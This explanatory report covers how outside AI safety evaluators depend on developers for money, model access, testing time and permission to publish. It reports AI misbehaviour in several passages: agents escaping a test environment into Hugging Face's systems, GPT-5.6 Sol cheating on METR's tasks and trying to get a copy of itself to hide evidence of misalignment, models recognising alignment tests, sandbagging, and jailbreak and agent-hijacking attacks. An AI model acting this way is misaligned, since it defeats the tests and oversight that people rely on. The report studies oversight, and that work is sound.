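# How outside AI safety evaluators depend on developers for money and access

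## Who are the outside evaluators, and what do they need from developers?

Developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, test those models before selling them. Several, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also let outsiders do part of the testing. An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or reviews its claims about their safety. Most are private, and a few are government institutes. Testing a model before its public release is called pre-deployment evaluation. Readers usually learn the results from the system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The developer usually chooses which evaluators to invite, what to show them and for how long.

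### What a test of shutdown would take

Suppose an outside group wants to know whether an unreleased model is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, oversight and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The group gives the model a long task, has an operator order it to stop halfway, and counts how often it obeys. If the model obeys every time, it may be corrigible, or it may have obeyed only because it recognised the test. Disobedience would also be hard to interpret. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model might resist shutdown because it is incorrigible or because shutdown would be bad by the operator's own standards. Telling these two apart requires some account of how the model reaches its decisions.

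The developer controls most of what could settle the matter. The group needs the model itself, preferably the version the developer means to release, and also versions without the safety layers. Commercial products filter inputs and outputs, and their models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" model, which answers anything. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guardrails on a released product can hide what a model is capable of. In the shutdown case, comparing versions would help show whether the obedience comes from the model or from something added around it. Evaluators also do elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. This often includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own data.

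Then there is the chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test that shows why it matters. The evaluator Apollo Research wanted to know whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, that is, underperform on purpose. It told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to erase some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which looks reassuring. But Apollo also read the reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison samples. A group that saw only the answers would have missed this. (The written reasoning is useful evidence only so far as it reflects what actually drives the answer, and nobody can take that for granted.)

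Checkpoints, saved versions of a model from given points in its training, would let the group see when the obedience first appeared, and training records might explain why. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the evaluator METR listed what outsiders would need to explain such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that they would need to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For deeper work, METR suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to measure their influence. It estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A group studying shutdown would want to do a similar search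 of the training data to learn how often training rewarded the model for stopping on command.

Evaluators also need a great deal of computing to run long tasks many times, which developers often cover with free credits. They need the developer's staff to set up their access and keep it working. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes interface faults that appear only after hours of running, severe limits on the number of queries, and models that change during an evaluation. When evaluators cannot check a fact themselves, they may have to settle for an attestation, in which the developer formally confirms something they learned from its staff. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Evaluators also need permission to publish, without which they may be unable to tell anyone what they found.

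All of this is usually called "access," which Charnock and colleagues divide into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Access to the model ranges from black-box, where the evaluator can only send prompts and read the responses, to white-box, where it can inspect and alter the model's internal workings. Without enough time, the other two can lose their value. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard among evaluators puts the time often needed at 20 or more business days.

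Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word can work out details of its size and design, as Charnock and colleagues note, and someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Every safeguard against these risks takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks with interfaces that keep the model on their own servers, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, but they concede that some of the newer privacy tools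 are not yet efficient enough to use at scale. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, accepted that deep access might be a hard engineering problem but saw no reason why plain query access, with and without filters, should be.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, which hides large differences in how much anyone has checked. Most commonly, an evaluator runs its own questions or tasks on a model and reports what the model did. The effort behind these tests varies widely. AI Lab Watch roughly estimates that in red-teaming, several subject experts each spend about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, whereas an evaluation team brings a partly automated set of tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop.

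Other reviewers assess a developer's own safety argument. They check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, and may never run the model. OpenAI took this route for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download. The company wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the big developers could run such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to criticise the method. Over several weeks, they suggested changes to the procedure. OpenAI made some of them and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This division of labour is sensible, but the reviewers have to rely on results they did not produce. In the shutdown case, a reviewer would look for gaps in the developer's argument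 that its model is corrigible.

An audit examines the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Useful sources, they say, include board minutes, incident reports, emails about approvals and informal conversations with employees. An auditor interested in shutdown would ask what rule the company has set for itself on corrigibility, who signed off on the model, and whether they followed the rule. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing in this full sense does not exist yet. But they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, so even their own scheme does not clearly separate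 a review from a modest audit.

### The organisations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) to assess whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in deception and in scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. SecureBio, another non-profit, covers biology, and the security company Irregular tests how well models can hack. Transluce is a non-profit research group whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide.

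Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to press for outside audits and help set standards for them (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI does no audits itself. Brundage is also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, so its account of how far current practice falls short comes from people who want more auditing. They include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know that practice first-hand.

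The main government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. For example, OpenAI reports that UK AISI, while testing GPT-5.5's safeguards, found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

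### From informal pilots to regular work

Outside testing for extreme risks began on a small scale in the first half of 2023, when ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. The team became an independent organisation at the end of that year and took the name METR. Many people came to believe it had audited the two companies' models.

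METR later clarified that its early work had not been auditing and had not provided meaningful oversight. The work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed to consider its findings when deciding whether to release a model. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never saw the final version, which had improved in ways relevant to the risk being tested. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the final version.

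In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch complained that even this access had lapsed. METR seemed to have had no special access since the 2023 pilots. The blog found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had apparently let UK AISI test Gemini models, with their safety training in place and without permission to fine-tune them. As far as the blog could tell, OpenAI and Anthropic were not sharing models with evaluators before release. It relied on public information, so it could have missed private arrangements, but METR said at about this time that it had no formal arrangements with developers.

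That complaint no longer describes the leading developers. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used its models' reasoning in their evaluations since GPT-5, and it has given some testers helpful-only versions. METR published summaries of its pre-deployment evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and by November it had reviewed parts of several Anthropic risk reports. Its staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a short version of what an embedded evaluator does, which is to work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. The Decoder notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for a May 2026 report.

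Only a few organisations have gained deeper access. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user. The deepest access they knew of among the pilots consisted of queries, some chain of thought, helpful-only versions of models, limited documents, private attestations and one staff interview. Evaluators still had almost no access to training data. If a developer invited it, a group studying the shutdown question could get much further than ARC Evals did in 2023, but it would probably still not learn how the behaviour arose.

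### Money and access

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, because the developer pays its fees and could stop paying them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron to show how much an auditor may have to lose by displeasing a client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, says that payment never depends on the results, and reports that some assessors decline it. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones.

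An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on it for access, because only the developer can provide its unreleased model. Free computing credits blur the line between money and access, since they are worth money and come from the company being tested. Beth Barnes, a senior figure at METR, wrote that the organization is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free access to models as one example. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR said that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for strong working relationships influenced the design of the exercise, including the offer of a silent exit, which is a participant's right to leave without the public learning that it took part.

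In return, developers want favourable findings from respected evaluators, because these are more credible than the developers' own tests. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR and the non-profit Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A reader commenting on the report praised the investigators' work but refused to call it independent, arguing that their access to future incidents was entirely up to OpenAI.

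This dependence raises two worries. The first is that tests may not stay secret. A held-out test uses questions and answers that the developer has not seen and so cannot train on, but to run it the evaluator normally has to send the questions to a model on the developer's machines. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. OpenAI says it has arranged, "where needed", for testers' data not to be stored. If the shutdown scenarios ended up in the training data, the next model might pass because it had already been trained on them.

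The other worry is that evaluators may not report candidly. An evaluator that finds a model faking obedience has to say so in a report that the developer may review before publication, sometimes asking for passages to be removed. The evaluator will also want to test the developer's next model. For both reasons, it might soften a conclusion or leave out an awkward detail, and outsiders who see only the published text couldn't easily tell.

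## How do private evaluators get access before a release, and on what terms?

Private evaluators get access to unreleased models by agreement with the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough of these agreements for readers to reconstruct a typical engagement, from the invitation to the published result.

### From invitation to publication

The developer decides whether to invite outside evaluators. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed companies about outside testing. OpenAI, answering about its reasoning model o3, named METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs among the testers. xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it intended to share its model with evaluators but preferred not to name them.

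An evaluator that accepts then signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI requires one from all its outside assessors and has published illustrative excerpts from its contracts. In these excerpts, "confidential information" covers the contract's terms, unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produces by using them. The evaluator's own test results therefore start out as OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator may publish non-commercial research if it leaves out confidential information and OpenAI first approves the text in writing.

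In one excerpt, these restrictions lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, and do not cover non-commercial research on a version that OpenAI has released to everyone. An evaluator could therefore repeat its tests on the public model and publish the results without asking permission. It could not do this with a helpful-only version, because the public never gets it.

In October 2026 Reuters reported on a contract it had seen that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies typically impose such terms on the firms they work with, but the terms matter more here because an evaluator's work is of little use to the public if the evaluator cannot report it.

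The two sides also agree on what to test. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended, meaning that the outside team applies its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a particular capability. But the agreement can limit the team to one subject. METR's agreement to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 covered only the model's effect on AI research and development (METR, 2026). In other engagements, the developer designs the exercise. For ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a helpful-only model, had them try scenarios of their own, and asked them to score how much the model's guidance would help a novice.

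Next, the developer supplies a checkpoint. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators a model it intends to release, and it provides more access when it agrees that the evaluation requires it. It told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as candidates for the final release, some without filters or refusal training. OpenAI capped the number of queries they could send, but at a higher limit than for ordinary customers. The developer also sets the dates for testing, since it decides when to provide a testable version and when to release the model.

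After the tests, the evaluator writes up its findings and the developer comments on them. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, though it shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it. An evaluator needs approval to publish a separate report. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval. METR (2026) repeated the statement word for word in June 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It explained that, under an informal understanding with OpenAI, the review would look for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about risk. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR concluded that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

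Anthropic used a slightly different procedure for Opus 5.5. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

These terms may be changing. Anthropic told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over the full text of reports. This is looser than the written approval in its 2025 excerpts. But Reuters was asking mainly about evaluators who work inside the companies, so it is unclear whether the looser terms extend to ordinary testing.

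### What deeper access adds

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only query a model cannot examine it rigorously. An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on what the evaluator thinks to try. Suppose that training has left a model with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An evaluator could send thousands of prompts without the trigger and see nothing wrong. Access to the model's internal workings allows a more directed search, because the evaluator can calculate which changes would push the model towards the behaviour. Casper also helped develop the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026, which build on the 2024 argument.

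Charnock and colleagues describe three levels:

- Access Level 1 is black-box access with basic information. The evaluator can query the model and its earlier checkpoints, read the chain of thought, use a helpful-only version and switch the safety filters on and off. It has at least 20 business days.
- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks each word, the probabilities behind those picks, and the responses of the safety filters. The developer also describes its own evaluation methods in detail.
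- Access Level 3 is white-box access. The evaluator can also retrain the model towards an objective of its own choosing, and read the developer's full test reports and a detailed account of the training data. It has more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 access for a minor update, Level 2 for a significant jump in capability, and Level 3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They think developers could offer Level 2 today. OpenAI, for example, had already let some outsiders fine-tune its models and see word probabilities. Their case for Level 3 has less practical evidence. White-box methods have uncovered hidden behaviour in models whose weights are public, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model.

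Each kind of access protects an evaluator against a particular mistake. Without a helpful-only version of the model, an evaluator can mistake a refusal for inability. SecureBio faced this problem when it compared a pre-release model with older ones on biology questions. Two of the older models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of the tests, but did better than the new model on those they answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have ranked these models too low. Access to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, helps prevent a similar mistake, since a model may fail to answer only because its instructions forbid it.

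Fine-tuning helps an evaluator test whether a model's good behaviour is stable. In the shutdown case, a model might obey every order but start to resist after a little retraining on unrelated work, which prompts alone might never reveal. With access to word probabilities, an evaluator can see that an answer was likely even if it did not come up in the sample, so it needs fewer runs for a reliable estimate. This works best when the behaviour shows in a short answer. Resistance that develops over hours of work is harder to detect from the probabilities of single words.

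Access to a model's internal state may expose sandbagging, because researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise internal patterns associated with deception. A probe can be wrong, but it does not depend on what the model writes.

Access can also include the developer's documents. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that full internal reports and transcripts could help an evaluator tell good behaviour from the effects of recognising or memorising tests. They would also show whether a developer had published only its most flattering runs.

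More access can also help evaluators catch false alarms. An evaluator with time to repeat a test may discover that a fault in its own setup caused an alarming result.

One kind of access can only partly make up for the lack of another. Seeing word probabilities saves evaluators time, which helps when the testing window is short. But a backdoor would be hard to find from outside even with the complete training data, and a team with only a week can make little use of a large set of documents.

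### How long evaluators get

Developers and evaluators only sometimes publish the length of the testing window. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with the help of an AI model, and spot-checked them. The table gives the figures for private evaluators, with METR's own account for the two most recent models.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
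|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
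| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

METR complained at the time that it had done its work on o3 in "only three weeks", which matches OpenAI's figure if OpenAI counted working days. In the same month, April 2025, the Financial Times reported that safety testing had become shorter. Outside testing of earlier models started longer before release, but those start dates are a poor guide to how long a formal evaluation had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and outside testers of GPT-4o started some two and a half months before launch. Those people were probing early versions by hand, and nobody published how long each of them had access.

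In the published figures, METR's access windows grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to about two weeks. Other evaluators, such as Apollo and SecureBio, have often had less time. None of the private evaluators in the table is on record as having had more than 15 working days, while Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 even for their lowest level of access.

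Evaluators sometimes get too little time to produce any finding. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later, before the model's release on February 5. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

Even with its experiments ready, an evaluator on a short schedule can miss rare behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model resists shutdown once in every 1,000 runs. The chance that it obeys in all of *n* independent runs is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one act of resistance is

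1 − 0.999ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing any resistance, the evaluator needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995 runs. Suppose each run is long and the available computing allows 50 a day. A window of ten business days gives 500 runs and a chance of about 39%. Twenty business days would raise the chance to 63%, and reaching 95% would take 60 business days, or twelve weeks.

If a model resists shutdown 0.1% of the time, an evaluator that tests it 500 times in ten days would more likely than not see no resistance. The evaluator could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the model resists less than about 0.6% of the time, which is six times the true rate. If customers gave the released model 100,000 shutdown orders a day, it would resist about 100 of them.

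The calculation may also make the evaluator's task look easier than it is, because it assumes the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. If the model recognises the test and behaves differently, more runs would not help.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

METR's two most recent pre-deployment evaluations show what evaluators can now get from the leading developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes such work as a way to understand the models' capabilities and to try out arrangements for outside evaluation.

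OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up the software that lets the model work as an agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Under the access levels defined by Charnock and colleagues, METR could do much of what Level 1 requires with the model, but did not have the access to fine-tuning or word probabilities that Level 2 requires.

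METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But the model cheated, exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking the rules of the task more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

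The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. Its standard method counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the figure above 270 hours, far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

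METR does not state which kind of access revealed the cheating. Both examples involve the model's actions in METR's own tasks, so a record of those actions could have been enough to detect it, and METR has also caught public models cheating. The chain of thought may have helped to separate deliberate cheating from honest mistakes. METR had to look beyond its own test to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on the long-term trend in capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends in part on the developer's own measurements.

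METR focused on testing capability rather than alignment, but it learned something about alignment from incidents that OpenAI shared. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, since worse tendencies would probably have been found too. By the same reasoning, a future model with fewer known incidents might be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. METR wrote that settling this question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-deployment evaluation doesn't provide.

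METR had query access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. It ran five tasks to help assess whether the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. One task was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested conceptual argument. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found moderate improvements over Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, but no sudden leap. On long tasks, the model still showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid, and METR thought it unlikely to automate AI research completely.

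Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) uses outside evidence with some care. Anthropic had determined from its internal measures that AI was not causing a sustained doubling in its pace of development, and it described METR's findings as consistent with that. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, but a hurried reader could take "consistent with" to mean that METR had checked the threshold.

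Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the evaluators METR and Frontier Design as having tested the model before release. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than recent models to act outside the limits it has been given. Anthropic bases this claim on its own tests. METR's evaluation provides no evidence for it, because METR did not assess the model's alignment.

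### Reviewing OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss

OpenAI tested whether malicious retraining could bring gpt-oss to the "High" level of risk in the company's safety policy, for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons. METR was one of the outside groups that reviewed the method.

OpenAI set narrow terms for the review. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It received a draft paper, a detailed description of the retraining data, and transcripts from an earlier model, o4-mini, that had been retrained the same way. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

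Without using the model itself, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests, but not this one. METR reasoned that the "High" rating might depend on ProtocolQA alone, and asked OpenAI to check the test and to retrain the model on more similar material. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test, reran all the models, and added protocols with deliberate errors to the retraining data.

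OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's counts by category add up to eight, probably because METR regarded one of the nine as only partly addressed. OpenAI followed five of the seven suggestions for improving its existing experiments, but only two of the six for adding new tests.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them. METR had also compared the draft paper with the published version on this point, but removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential. METR said its conclusions had not changed. The review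 improved the measurement, but outsiders still could not see what result would have counted as dangerous.

### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes the fullest case for limiting evaluators' access. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting model weights and training data. Assessors should show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. The Forum points out that a detailed description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. It adds that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that repeating them exactly may be impossible if sharing the methods would reveal trade secrets or the developer cannot safely share its infrastructure.

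The Forum also doubts that there are enough good evaluators, because few organisations can do rigorous and secure work, their methods vary in quality, and few people know both a dangerous field and how to draw out a model's capabilities. It wants deeper testing for riskier models, so a targeted check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. OpenAI argues that deeper access requires strict security measures, which it has to keep updating as models improve. It reviews evaluators' publications for secrets and factual accuracy. METR accepts part of this case and considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for sensitive material that an evaluator has disclosed by accident.

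The risk of leaks is a strong reason to restrict access to weights, and to instructions that would help someone get round a safeguard. It is a much weaker reason for short access windows, because an evaluator with the same query access for 20 days instead of ten would learn few additional secrets. To justify short windows, developers have to argue that longer ones take up staff time and delay releases. Charnock and colleagues add that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing something quite different from the product. These are real drawbacks, though a developer could reduce them by bringing evaluators in earlier and giving them a short second look at the final version.

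Trade secrets raise a harder problem. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Some overlap is unavoidable, since training data can explain a model's behaviour and also give a competitor an advantage. But a competitor would learn little about how to build a model from the threshold for calling one dangerous, so OpenAI's refusal to show METR its criteria for gpt-oss is much harder to defend on grounds of trade secrecy.

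## Are government institutes any less dependent?

Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, so no developer can pressure them by cancelling a contract. But the institutes still need access to developers' unreleased models, which they have obtained much as METR and Apollo have, through agreements that developers were free to refuse. There is no documented case of a developer suppressing either institute's findings, but the US government told CAISI to stop publishing.

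### The agreements since 2024

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the US institute early access to the company's next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The institute, then named the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. On August 29 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they cover access to major new models before and after release, joint research on measuring risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*,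 describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

NIST's announcement doesn't specify a minimum time for testing, what stays confidential, who may publish the results, or whether a company may review a report first. On these points it is less informative than the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published for private evaluators.

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both institutes. The two institutes also have a memorandum with each other to share research and testing.

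After Donald Trump returned to office, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the US institute its current mission and the name CAISI. The government then renegotiated the existing partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. This announcement, too, contains no terms on confidentiality or publication.

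The announcement soon came down. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The text survives in a bulletin NIST sent to subscribers.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. Thirty days is about 21 business days, slightly more than the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend and about twice what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer much less. The White House finished a framework for these tests by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure whether a model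 can carry out cyberattacks and that companies take part voluntarily. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date.

### If a developer refuses

Neither institute can force a developer to share a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, notes that nobody at the companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. If xAI declined to share its next model, for example, CAISI could test the public version like any other customer, or ask more powerful officials to pressure the company. The European Commission, by contrast, has a legal power to evaluate models.

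Those officials have considerable power over developers. In mid-2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter in which five Democratic senators say OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. These actions give developers good reason to cooperate when a government tester asks for a model. The agreements may therefore be less voluntary in practice than on paper, though nobody has shown that fear of such measures got CAISI a model it would not otherwise have received.

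CAISI had little part in using this power. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was apparently briefed on the Anthropic model's capabilities, and that his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. The senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a statutory process. If officials restrict a model for reasons that have little to do with its test results, a developer gains little by helping CAISI test it well.

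### Findings that OpenAI published

Some of the institutes' most detailed results from 2025 were published by the company they had tested. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, and it later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then got round those protections by also manipulating the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

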